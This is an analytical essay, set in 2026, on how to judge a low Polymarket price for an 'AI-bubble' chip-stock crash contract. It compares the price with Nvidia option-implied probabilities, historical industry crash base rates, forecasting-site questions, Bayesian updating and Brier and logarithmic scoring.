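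The launch did not happen on time. On 19 August the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, asked the public whether computing power was ready for such contracts. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) lists its concerns: most deals are private, prices vary widely between providers and regions, and a few large suppliers might be able to manipulate an index. The Google deal, which illustrates the first two, works out at about $11.50 per chip-hour. That is roughly twice the B200's index price in June, presumably because the deal covers newer chips or extra services. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* warns that a hedge can fail if the index doesn't follow the price of the capacity a customer actually uses.

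*CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, complained that Kalshi already offered a similar product while CME's went through a long review. Kalshi soon lost that advantage. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds eye compute futures as brokers prepare for AI derivatives market* reports that the regulator stopped exchanges from listing computing contracts until the comment period ended, and that Kalshi withdrew its own. *Trump administration orders Kalshi to scrap AI price tracker* (Albergotti and Hoffman, 2026) gives national security as the reason for a government order to Kalshi in September. The two reports may describe separate steps. Either way, a company that had relied on Kalshi to hedge its autumn rents would have had to look elsewhere, even if the exchange could still pay what it owed.

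The comment period closed on 20 October, and the regulator received more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). Three days later, Duffy still hoped for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*). CME's rivals Nodal and Architect were also still seeking approval on 18 November (Srinivasan, 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*).

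The futures therefore have no trading record yet. Brokers expect AI developers, cloud companies and hedge funds to use them, and an executive at the broker BGC Group told Bloomberg that there would be "significant interest" from hedgers. BGC would earn commissions on their trades, so its forecast is weak evidence. Hedgers have not yet made GPU-price markets noticeably deeper or more accurate, mainly because they have had only small yes-or-no contracts to trade, and for only a few months.

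## Stock options as a check on the AI-bubble price

The AI-bubble contract depended mainly on how far the share prices of Nvidia and the chip fund SOXX would fall. Investors bet on the same falls in the options market, with far more money. Options Analysis Suite's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA) Volatility Skew* (2026) reports that investors held 234,700 contracts of one kind of Nvidia option, which pays if the shares end below $100, on 6 November 2026. Those contracts were worth about $11.7 million, while all the Yes shares in the AI-bubble contract were worth about $17,400 in June.

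Options trading grew during the sell-off. *Nvidia* (2026), on the German site FinanzNachrichten.de, reported on 24 November that trading in Nvidia options had reached a record 11 million contracts. One investor spent $93 million on options that pay if another chip fund falls, according to EconoTimes' *Investor Spends $93 Million on Puts Betting Semiconductor ETF Will Fall* (2026).

No single option pays on exactly the same event as the AI-bubble contract, so comparing the two markets takes several steps.

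### From two puts to a probability

A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, called the strike, until an expiry date. A $150 put is worth $30 at expiry if the share price is $120, and nothing if it is above $150. On 6 November, with Nvidia's shares at $187.35, these were the prices of two puts expiring on 15 January 2027:

| Strike | Best offer to buy, per share | Best offer to sell, per share | Implied volatility |
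|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0.48 | $0.52 | 76.4% |
| $150 | $3.85 | $4.00 | 56.8% |

A put pays more the further the shares fall, whereas a Yes share always pays $1. The economists Douglas Breeden and Robert Litzenberger showed in 1978 how to get from one to the other. Suppose a trader buys a $121 put and sells a $119 put. If the shares end below $119, the pair pays $2 however far they have fallen. If they end above $121, it pays nothing. Half of this pair works like a Yes share on Nvidia ending below about $120, and its price is the risk-neutral probability. For any two strikes K1 and K2, with K2 the higher,

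chance of ending below ≈ (price of K2 put − price of K1 put) / (K2 − K1)

This leaves out interest, which is small over a few weeks.

For the two puts in the table, the formula gives (3.925 − 0.50) / 50, or 6.9%. The strikes are too far apart to give the chance for any one level, so we can conclude only that the chance of ending below $100 was less than 6.9% and the chance of ending below $150 was more than 6.9%.

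Implied volatility helps to fill in the levels between. Volatility measures how widely a share price swings, and at 45% a year a typical daily move is just under 3%. A put's implied volatility is the volatility that makes the standard Black–Scholes formula give the put's market price. Among Nvidia puts with the same expiry date, those with low strikes have higher implied volatilities, because large sudden falls are more common than the formula assumes and sellers want to be paid for the risk. If the formula described shares perfectly, all these puts would have the same implied volatility.

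The relevant price for the AI-bubble contract is half of Nvidia's record close, or about $120. The record was about $237 according to Wise's figures, but it was probably nearer $239, because Bannon (2026) reports in *NVIDIA (NASDAQ:NVDA) Stock Jumps 2.1%* that the shares were at $238.90 the day before the record.

If implied volatility falls in a straight line between the $100 and $150 strikes, it is 70.5% at $115 and 66.6% at $125. The Black–Scholes formula then prices those puts at $1.03 and $1.57. Dividing the 54-cent difference by the $10 gap between the strikes gives a chance of about 5.4% that Nvidia would end below about $120 on 15 January.

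### Touching a level and ending below it

For the AI-bubble contract, one Nvidia close at half its record on any day up to 31 December is enough, even if the shares recover by the end of the year.

In the simplest model, a share that has just fallen to $120 is equally likely to end the year above or below it. A share must touch $120 before it can end below it, so the chance of touching that level is twice the chance of ending the year below it. Counting only closing prices lowers the chance of touching a distant level by roughly a fifth, because some falls reverse before the end of the day.

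### A 50% fall within 82 days

On 10 October, when Polymarket posted its 6%, the contract had 82 days left and Nvidia was near its record. Let σ be the yearly volatility, T the time left in years and N the cumulative normal distribution. If the share price has no upward or downward drift, the chance of ending at half the record or lower is

N((σ²T/2 − ln 2) / (σ√T))

To get the chance of touching half the record at any moment, add

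2 × N((−σ²T/2 − ln 2) / (σ√T))

| Yearly volatility | Chance of ending at half or lower | Chance of touching half |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| 70% | 2.7% | 5.1% |

The answer depends heavily on volatility. Raising it from 45% to 70% makes a touch about 30 times as likely. The right input is the implied volatility of puts with strikes near $120, but no quotes for such puts from early October have been found, so these figures are illustrative.

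Other figures narrow the range somewhat. Traders Magazine's *Scramble for Downside Hedges Fuels VIX Surge Ahead of MegaCap Earnings* (2026) reports that the VIX, an index of implied volatility for the S&P 500, rose 5 points to 20 in the week after 9 October, so it must have been only about 15 on that date. For Nvidia options with strikes near the share price, implied volatility was 42.65% on 18 March, according to AlphaQuery's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* (2026), and 44.5% on 28 July, just after a scare about Nvidia's finances, according to Amberson (2026). A figure of 45% is therefore a reasonable guess for such options in early October, though perhaps a little high for a calm week.

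Puts with much lower strikes would have had a higher implied volatility. On 6 November the $100 put's implied volatility was about a third higher than that of options near the share price. Raising 45% by a third gives 60%, which implies about a 2% chance that Nvidia would touch half its record price by New Year. For the same model to give 6%, volatility would have to be about 72%.

### Limits on the price of the whole contract

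The contract requires three of six conditions to be met. Options give separate probabilities for only two of them, the falls in Nvidia and SOXX, but these probabilities still limit what the contract can be worth.

Suppose Super Micro's earlier fall counts as one condition, so that two of the other five must also happen. The average number that happen equals the sum of their five probabilities. Every outcome in which the contract pays contributes at least two to that average, so

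chance of a payout ≤ (sum of the five probabilities) / 2

As an invented example, suppose the chances for 10 October are 2% for Nvidia, 10% for SOXX and 0.5% for each of the other three conditions. They add up to 13.5%, so the contract can't be worth more than 6.75 cents.

A tighter limit often applies. If a payout requires two conditions, at least one of them must be something other than SOXX's fall, so the chance of a payout can't exceed the sum of the other four chances, which is 3.5%. If the bankruptcy, acquisition and chip-rent conditions are too unlikely to matter, the limit is the smaller of the Nvidia and SOXX chances, or 2%.

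The true figure should be close to that limit, because Nvidia's shares could hardly halve without a deep fall in other chip stocks. SOXX was close to its threshold when Nvidia was still far from its own. On 5 November SOXX's assets were worth about 40% less than at their peak, while Nvidia was only about 22% below its record the next day.

If the Nvidia condition had a 2% chance of being met, 6 cents would be a fair price only if the bankruptcy, acquisition and chip-rent conditions had a combined chance of at least 4%. Even 4% would be enough only if, whenever one of those three was met, another condition, such as SOXX's fall, was always met too.

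If Super Micro didn't count, a payout would be less likely, so the limits would still hold. They could fail if voters wrongly settled the contract as Yes, or if the disputed 90-day window stayed open past the deadline, so that the shares had longer to fall.

### After the November falls

iShares (2026), which runs SOXX, valued the fund's assets at $130.96 a share on 5 November, 40.04% below their 52-week high of $218.41 and 9 cents under the contract's threshold. But the contract uses the fund's closing price on the stock exchange, which can differ from the value of its assets by more than 9 cents.

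SOXX had almost certainly met its condition by 25 November, which is inside the 90-day window on any of the likely readings. iShares reported a year-to-date return of 50.04% on 4 November and 27.74% on 25 November. Together with the fund's value of $150.32 on 4 November, those returns imply a value of about $128 on 25 November, 41% below the high. The closing price would have had to be more than 2% above the value of the assets to miss the threshold, and for a large fund the difference is usually far smaller.

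If Super Micro also counted, only Nvidia was missing. Nvidia's shares closed at $145.98 on 19 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Ends at $145.98 as Shares Hit a Fresh 52-Week Low*). The next day they fell 12%, to 46% below their record, after Reuters reported that the US securities regulator was examining possible accounting problems (Phillips, 2026, *Nvidia Stock Plunges 12% After Reuters Reports an SEC Probe*). The last row of the table below uses an assumed volatility and a share price calculated from the 26% loss for the month reported in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026).

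| Date | Nvidia share price | Days left | Volatility near $120 | Chance of a close at $120 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November | $187.35 | 55 | 68% | 6–9% |
| 20 November | $128.61 | 41 | 70% | 65–72% |
| 27 November | about $151 | 34 | 60% (assumed) | 15–18% |

The higher figure in each range uses one volatility for all strikes. The lower figure comes from doubling the two-put estimate, to include cases where the price touches the threshold before expiry, and then reducing it because only closing prices count. It is lower because implied volatility falls as the strike rises, which narrows the price gap between neighbouring puts. The volatility for 20 November comes from Options Analysis Suite's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA) IV/HV History* (2026), which shows the $100 January put at $3.60 to $3.80, more than seven times its price two weeks earlier.

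On 20 November Nvidia's stock was only a 7% fall away from the last threshold. Any Yes share still on sale near 6 cents that day would have been a great bargain, even for a buyer who saw a 50% chance that voters would refuse to count Super Micro. But the two markets can't be compared on the same date, because the put prices are missing for October and the contract's price is missing for November.

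### What a gap would mean, and what it would cost to close

If the 2% estimate for early October is about right, the contract cost roughly three times what options implied. Demand for crash insurance can't easily explain the gap, because it raises put prices too. If anything, that premium in puts means the real chance of Nvidia halving was below 2%. More likely reasons are that traders overpaid for a cheap share, gave the other three conditions a real chance or hadn't looked at option prices.

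A trader who trusted the 2% could have bought 10,000 No shares at 94 cents, for $9,400. The expected profit would have been $400, or about $316 after subtracting $84 in lost interest at 4% a year. That would hardly justify the time a professional would need to read the rules. Even this profit assumes that 10,000 shares were on offer at that price, which is doubtful in such a thin market.

Puts could remove most of the risk from such a trade. If Nvidia closed at $120 or lower before 15 January, the owner of a $150 put could exercise it and collect about $30 a share or more. On 6 November, one contract covering 100 Nvidia shares cost $400. After a close at $120, it would have paid about $3,000, enough to cover the loss on 3,000 No shares, so the hedge cost 13.3 cents per No share.

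This puts a ceiling on the Yes price that doesn't depend on any formula or estimate of volatility. If the other three conditions were negligible, a trader who bought No shares and puts together on 6 November would have been almost sure of a profit at any Yes price above 13.3 cents. At 20 cents, the profit would have been about $200 on $2,800 of capital, before fees. In most cases the trader could also have recovered some money by selling the puts later, so the true value of a Yes share was well below the ceiling.

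Trading on the opposite gap is harder. If Yes shares are too cheap, a trader can buy them and sell puts, but must pay the owners of the puts if Nvidia falls. The trader would lose heavily if Nvidia halved and voters then settled the contract as No. A stockbroker is also unlikely to accept Polymarket shares as security for the puts.

*Toward Black Scholes for Prediction Markets* (2025) argues that professionals who post offers on event contracts lack the related instruments that options traders use to pass on their risk. Nvidia puts are a partial substitute here, but they don't protect against the purchase of OpenAI or a surprising vote.

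### Why option prices are also imperfect

The two-put method relies on small differences between prices, so small errors matter. If two puts with strikes $5 apart have prices that are uncertain by 2 cents each, the implied probability could be wrong by 0.8 percentage points, which is tolerable when the probability is 40% but not when it is 1%. Mismatched expiry dates also distort the estimate. The January puts expired 15 days after the contract's deadline, and adjusting for those days cut the chance of ending below $120 from 5.4% to about 3.8%.

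Separate options on Nvidia and SOXX also do not directly measure how often the two fall together. The limits above avoid this problem only because the fund's fall was much more likely than Nvidia's.

A deep market can also be wrong about rare events. At the illustrative 60% volatility, Nvidia had about a 0.3% chance of falling from its record to $128.61 within 41 days, and it did. At 70% volatility, the chance was still only about 1%. Much of the fall came from a scandal and a reported investigation into the company, and a model of ordinary price swings handles such events badly. Any historic fall also looks improbable beforehand. Still, this one is some evidence that a 2% chance of Nvidia halving was too low. The thin market's price of 6 cents may have been closer to the truth, though possibly by luck.

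### Published comparisons

Researchers have rarely compared event contracts with options on the same outcome, because few contracts have a matching option. Portnaya (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Match Option Prices?*, found three that do, all Polymarket contracts from 2023 on whether Bitcoin would be above a stated price at the end of August or September. The crypto exchange Binance listed options with the same strikes and nearly the same expiry times. For each hour, Portnaya used the option's implied volatility to calculate the fair price of a Yes share and compared it with Polymarket's price.

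Polymarket's prices were higher on average than those implied by options. For Bitcoin ending September above $27,000, a Yes share cost 40.4 cents, while options implied a price of 34.8 cents. Across all three contracts, the average gap was 6.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 9.4. When a gap opened, about half of it closed within four hours.

The gap was widest when the options implied a low probability and when more time remained, and both were true of the AI-bubble contract on 10 October. When the option-implied probability was 10 points lower, the gap was about 4 points wider, which supports the idea that traders overpay for unlikely outcomes. But the estimates can't be applied to a contract with months left. Each extra day went with a gap almost 2 points wider, so the AI-bubble contract's remaining 82 days would add more than 150 points, or $1.50, to the price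 of a share that pays at most $1.

Trading costs would have absorbed much of the gap. Portnaya estimated that fees and half the spreads on the two exchanges totaled 4.3 points on average for the September contract. Costs and measurement error could explain the gap in 59% of hours. A simulated strategy that bought on one exchange and hedged on the other made 16 trades and earned 6.7% a trade after costs, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.8% to a gain of 14.3%.

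The September gap was 12.5 points instead of 5.6 when the benchmark was options from another exchange, Deribit, though the two comparisons covered different hours. Four contracts on the cryptocurrency Ethereum had an average gap of 1.3 points, most of it from one contract that was 19 points too expensive.

The calculation also uses a single implied volatility for each option, although implied volatility is higher at lower strikes. Accounting for this should narrow the gap, not widen it as Portnaya argues. It lowers the estimated chance of ending below a strike, as it did for Nvidia at $120, and so raises the chance of ending above it, which is the outcome these contracts paid on.

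Three Bitcoin contracts from two months are a small sample, even with hundreds of hourly prices. On balance, they suggest that Polymarket's Yes shares were too expensive, but by an uncertain amount. Most of the prices were also far above 6 cents. The contracts paid according to Bitcoin's final price, so valuing them didn't require estimating the chance of touching a level or of two falls happening together.

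## How to judge whether a 6-cent crash price is informative

Anyone who saw Polymarket's post on 10 October 2026 could have checked the 6% in four steps before relying on it. The first is to read the contract's rules, which define the event being priced. The second is to check the market's depth, because there is no point correcting a price at which nobody can trade. The third is to correct the price for known biases, and the last is to compare it with options, which give a separate estimate.

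| Check | Effect on the 6% |
|---|---|
| What exactly pays | Up to about 6.7%, if Yes holders had a one-in-ten chance of losing a dispute after a crash |
| Spread and depth | No clear direction; 5–7% with a 2-cent spread, 4–8% with a 4-cent spread |
| Tied-up money | Down to 5.2%, if traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere |
| Record of cheap contracts | Down to 4–5%, including the effect of tied-up money |
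| Hedging demand | Down again, to about 3–4.5% |
| Options | About 2–3% for Nvidia halving, which the contract almost certainly needed |

The contract's rules matter more than the small correction in the first row suggests, because the contract pays out only if chip stocks crash deeply by New Year. The chance of a more loosely defined AI slump was probably higher, but the price doesn't show how much higher.

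The second row uses assumed spreads because the order book for 10 October has not been found. The last known spread between the best buy and sell offers was 4.4 cents in early June, when the contract cost much more. Visitors to Polymarket's site on 10 October could have seen the actual spread, which would have been the most useful number on the page for judging the price.

The biases overlap, so subtracting each one in full would correct too much. The payout records already include some hedging demand, though probably not much, since few of the contracts were about crashes. The fifth row ignores this overlap, so it may be slightly too low.

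### An options estimate without hindsight

The earlier options estimate of 2% relied partly on November prices, which weren't available in October. An example from January avoids this problem. Entropic Thoughts' *Nvidia Stock Crash Prediction*, a blog post, estimates the chance that Nvidia, then at about $184, would close below $100 on any day in 2026. Options with a $100 strike implied daily price moves of 3.1%, compared with 2.2% for a strike near the share price, so the implied volatility for a deep fall was about 40% higher. Raising October's likely volatility of 45% by the same proportion gives 63%. At that volatility, Nvidia had about a 2.8% chance of falling to half its record high by New Year, or a little over 2% if only closing prices count.

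The blog's own final guess was much higher, at 10%. Its simulation gave a 24% chance of a close below $100, which the blog lowered first to 14%, using a method published by the Bank of England, and then to 10%. Most of the difference comes from the deadline. The blog's question had 340 days to run, and a share price can move much further in 340 days than in 82. At a volatility of 50%, roughly what the $100 options implied, the chance of the price halving within 82 days is about 0.5%.

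The Bank of England's method corrects for the premium that investors pay for protection. The correction seems reasonable at 24%, but the same curve would turn a 2% chance into about 0.3%. The blog borrowed a version fitted to a share index, and there must have been few crashes to fit that end of the curve, so the direction of the correction is more certain than its size. Martin and Shi (2025) report in *Forecasting Crashes with a Smile* that option prices overstate the chance of a crash, most of all in frightening times and for shares that swing more than the market. Nvidia is such a share, but markets were calm on 10 October. An estimate of 1% to 2% for the real chance that Nvidia would halve was therefore defensible.

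A crash price can also be checked against the prices of related contracts. 24/7 Wall St. lists a second Polymarket post from the same morning, which gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of October. If both prices were right, the bubble contract had at most a 15% chance (0.06/0.40) of paying out after a pause. A trader who thought a pause had more than a 15% chance of sinking chip stocks had to disagree with at least one price.

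### How often booming industries have crashed

A base rate is how often similar events have happened before. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) provides one for US industries from 1926 to 2014. It measures how often an industry's shares fell by at least 40% within two years, and how that frequency depended on the industry's gains over the previous two years. An industry counted as booming only if its gain passed a threshold both in absolute terms and relative to the market.

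The last two columns below convert their results to shorter periods by assuming that the daily risk was constant.

| Gain over the previous two years | Fell 40% within two years | Equivalent for one year | Equivalent for 82 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 14% | 7% | 1.7% |
| Any, after 1970 | 11% | 6% | 1.3% |
| 50% or more | 20% | 11% | 2.5% |
| 100% or more | 53% | 31% | 8% |
| 150% or more | 80% | 55% | 17% |

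Chip stocks probably belong in one of the two bottom rows, because the chip fund SOXX rose from about $100 a share at the start of 2026 to a high of $218 that year. A reader who used the 14% average for all industries would have ignored that rise.

But the bottom rows are based on little data. Greenwood and colleagues found only 40 gains of 100% or more and 15 of 150% or more, and many happened at the same time. For example, four of the 40 were in technology industries in the late 1990s. Results from other countries were similar, with crash rates of 50% after a 100% gain and 67% after a 150% gain.

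The conversion to 82 days also probably overstates the risk for an industry near its record, which has to lose the full 40% before the deadline. Nine of the 40 industries that had doubled began a crash within three months, so at most 22% can have finished one by then. The true figure must be lower, because not all nine would have fallen the full 40% so quickly. But crashes tend to be sudden. In 17 of the 21 that followed a doubling, the industry lost at least 20% in a single month.

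These rates cover only one of the AI-bubble contract's conditions. Nvidia's stock price also had to halve, and I found no published count of how often leading stocks do so within three months of a record. Neither of two past Nvidia slumps would have met both conditions within 82 days of the stock's record. Nvidia fell 56% from its record close on 1 October 2018 to 24 December, but the main chip-stock index lost only about a quarter of its value. From late 2021 to October 2022, Nvidia lost about two-thirds and the index more than 40%, but the fall took almost a year.

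The base rate is therefore consistent with a 6% probability only if chip stocks were as fragile as the bottom rows suggest and Nvidia fell with them. The base rate is better evidence against a probability of 20% or 30% over such a short period.

### What people on forecasting sites expected

People who state a crash probability without betting on it often give a high one. In a survey by the investment firm Elm Wealth (2025), only 2% of respondents put the chance of a crash below 5%. Elm Wealth also calculated that if the market had a 30% chance of falling by 30% at some point in the coming year, a put that pays after such a fall would be worth 4.3% of the market's value. The put actually cost 1.0%, which by the same arithmetic implies a chance of only about 7%.

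Forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Manifold fall between surveys and markets. They had several questions about an AI crash, but the definitions varied widely:

- Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop by X date?* requires MAGS, a fund that holds seven of the largest US technology companies, to fall 35% within ten trading days.
- Manifold's *AI bubble pops in 2026?* needs only a sustained 20% fall in the same seven companies, often called the Magnificent Seven, over three months. A 15% fall in the Nasdaq-100 also counts if major news outlets blame an AI bubble.
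- Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?* depends on at least three major news outlets describing an AI crash, together with a long fall in AI shares or in venture funding.
- On the site Good Judgment Open, the user zilvinas asked when the Nasdaq-100 would first close 40% below its record.
- Metaculus had one question on Nvidia closing below $100 in 2026 and another on a crash in the Magnificent Seven before 2027.

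The table again converts each forecast to 82 days by assuming a constant daily risk, counting from the middle of the month when only the month of the forecast is known.

| Question | Forecast in 2026 | Equivalent for 82 days |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, Nvidia below $100 | 7.2% in June | 3% |
| Good Judgment Open, Nasdaq-100 down 40% between 3 August and 31 December | 8% in January | 4% |
| Manifold, press reports of a burst bubble before 2028 | 39% in April | 6% |
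| Manifold, Magnificent Seven down 20% | 25% in March | 8% |
| Manifold, MAGS down 35% in ten days | 20% in May | 8% |
| Metaculus, Magnificent Seven crash | 25% in June | 11% |

The Nvidia question is the closest match to the contract and had the most forecasters, 791 against 37 for Metaculus's other question. Its $100 target was slightly harder to reach than a halving, because half of Nvidia's record price was more than $100. Even so, the 7.2% forecast was far below the price of a Yes share on Polymarket in June, which was about 20 cents. Nvidia had to halve in almost any plausible case in which the contract paid, so one of the two figures was probably wrong.

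Several of the higher forecasts are hard to believe. A 35% fall in ten trading days is much rarer than a 20% fall in three months, yet Manifold's users gave the two almost the same chance. The Nasdaq-100 didn't fall 35% that fast even in the spring of 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst. Metaculus forecasters gave a 41.5% chance of the US stock market falling more than 10% in a single week before 2027, though falls of that size have happened only a handful of times since 1950. Some of the 44 forecasters on that question may not have updated their answers for months.

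Users also argued about the definitions. The MAGS question originally required a 20% fall, but its author raised the threshold to 35% after one user objected that a 20% fall would merely return the fund to its price of three months earlier. Another complaint was that the fund could lose half its value "a little too slowly" and the question would still resolve as No. On the question that depends on press reports, a user was nervous about betting on No because a few news outlets might call an ordinary scare the end of the bubble. If other sceptics felt the same, the vague wording may have kept the price too high.

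Earlier Metaculus questions resolved No. In January 2025, 17 forecasters gave a 15% chance on *Will the bubble in the Magnificent Seven pop before March 28, 2025?* (Metaculus, 2025). In November 2025, 80 forecasters gave a 1% chance on *Will the bubble in the Magnificent Seven pop before 2026?* (Dumbledores_Army, 2024).

### A range for 10 October

A reader on 10 October could reasonably have replaced the 6% with a range of 2% to 7%. Options support the low end, and the Metaculus forecast on Nvidia and the corrected contract price fall in the middle. The high end allows for a wide spread, a dispute over the rules and the high crash rate of industries that have doubled. The lower half of the range seems more likely, because the evidence for it comes from markets with more money or questions with more forecasters.

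This is a judgement rather than a confidence interval. Someone who trusted option prices completely could defend 1%, while someone who thought chip stocks were in a bubble as extreme as the dot-com bubble could defend 10%. The checks still help rule out misreadings of a headline, such as treating 6% as a precise probability.

### When a low price is evidence

A low price is evidence against a crash only if it is less likely to appear when a crash is coming than when none is. Bayes' rule shows how much a reader should then change their mind:

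odds after seeing the price = odds before × (chance of this price if a crash is coming / chance of this price if none is coming)

Suppose a reader starts with a 10% estimate of a crash, or odds of 1 to 9. In a responsive market, informed traders notice some warning signs and buy Yes shares. The price might therefore be about 6 cents before only 20% of crashes, but in 40% of quiet periods. A 6-cent price would then be half as likely before a crash as in a quiet period, so the reader's odds would fall to 1 to 18, or a probability of 5.3%.

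If nobody is paying attention, the contract might show about 6 cents 40% of the time whether or not a crash is coming. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the price gives the reader no reason to move from 10%.

| Chance of a 6-cent price if a crash is coming | Chance if none is coming | Estimate after starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 5.3% |
| 32% | 40% | 8.2% |
| 40% | 40% | 10% |

Traders can respond to a crash in advance only if there are warning signs, and Greenwood and colleagues found that there often are. Booms that ended in a crash were more likely to have rising volatility, more new share issues and faster gains towards the end. But they also found that prices peaked an average of six months after an industry's shares had first doubled, and rose another 30% in that time. Traders who saw the danger early would have lost money on several short-dated crash contracts before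 one paid.

The AI-bubble contract's price history is mixed evidence that its price was informative. The rise in late July suggests that some traders were following the news, but nothing known explains the 6-cent price in April, and from mid-June the price mostly fell as the deadline approached. A contract that loses value this way will have a low price in October whether or not a crash is coming. The middle row of the table therefore seems to fit this market better than the first, although the exact ratio is a guess.

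### How little one outcome can settle

Suppose someone thinks the true chance on 10 October was equally likely to be 6% or 12%. A payout is twice as likely at 12%, so if the contract pays, their confidence in the 12% figure should rise from 50% to about 67%. If it doesn't pay, their confidence in the 6% figure should rise only from 50% to 51.6%, because the chance of that result is 94% under one figure and 88% under the other. It would take 11 No results in a row to favour 6% as strongly as one Yes favours 12%.

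NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in a statistics handbook from the US standards agency, gives a formula for how many cases a reliable test needs. Let p₀ be the rate being tested and p₁ the alternative. For a test that wrongly rejects p₀ 5% of the time and detects p₁ 80% of the time, the number of contracts is

((1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

With rates of 6% and 12%, this comes to about 152 contracts. A correction that NIST also describes raises the number to 169. Distinguishing 6% from 3%, which is closer to the actual disagreement between Polymarket and options, would take about 410 contracts.

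The formula assumes that the contracts are independent. With one independent crash contract every three months, 152 of them would take 38 years. Listing more contracts at once doesn't help much, since crash contracts tend to pay together. If each period has m contracts and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, then N contracts are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 15 contracts in each of ten periods and a correlation of 0.5, all 150 are worth about 19.

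### How scoring rules treat small probabilities

Exchanges and researchers often summarise accuracy with an average Brier score, the squared gap between price and outcome. This average can hide large errors in crash prices. If an event's true chance is q and its price is p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part comes from the uncertainty of the event, and only the second comes from a wrong price. If an event with a 2% chance is priced at 6 cents, the price is three times what it should be, but the error adds only 0.0016 to the score, the same as pricing a 50% event at 54 cents.

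An exchange's average score can fail to reveal that every crash price is three times too high. Suppose an exchange has 900 ordinary contracts whose scores average 0.20, and 100 crash contracts with a true chance of 2%. The average score across all 1,000 contracts is 0.1820 if the crash contracts cost 2 cents and 0.1821 if they cost 6 cents.

The logarithmic score depends on ratios instead. It is −ln(the probability given to what happened), and lower is better, as with the Brier score.

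| True chance | Price | Added to the Brier score | Added to the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54¢ | 0.0016 | 0.0032 |
| 2% | 6¢ | 0.0016 | 0.0189 |

The logarithmic score penalises the crash error about six times as heavily as the other error. It also separates low prices more sharply than the Brier score when a crash happens. A price of 1 cent scores 4.6 and a price of 0.1 cents scores 6.9, while their Brier scores are almost equal, at 0.98 and 0.998.

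The drawback of this sensitivity is that one crash can dominate the average over hundreds of contracts, and a price of zero for an event that happens gives an infinite score. The logarithmic score also doesn't reduce the number of crashes needed to judge a market. For one contract, the logarithmic scores of a 6% and a 12% forecast differ by 0.69 after a Yes and 0.07 after a No. These differences are the logarithms of the ratios in the earlier comparison, so a single No is still almost no evidence of which forecast was better.
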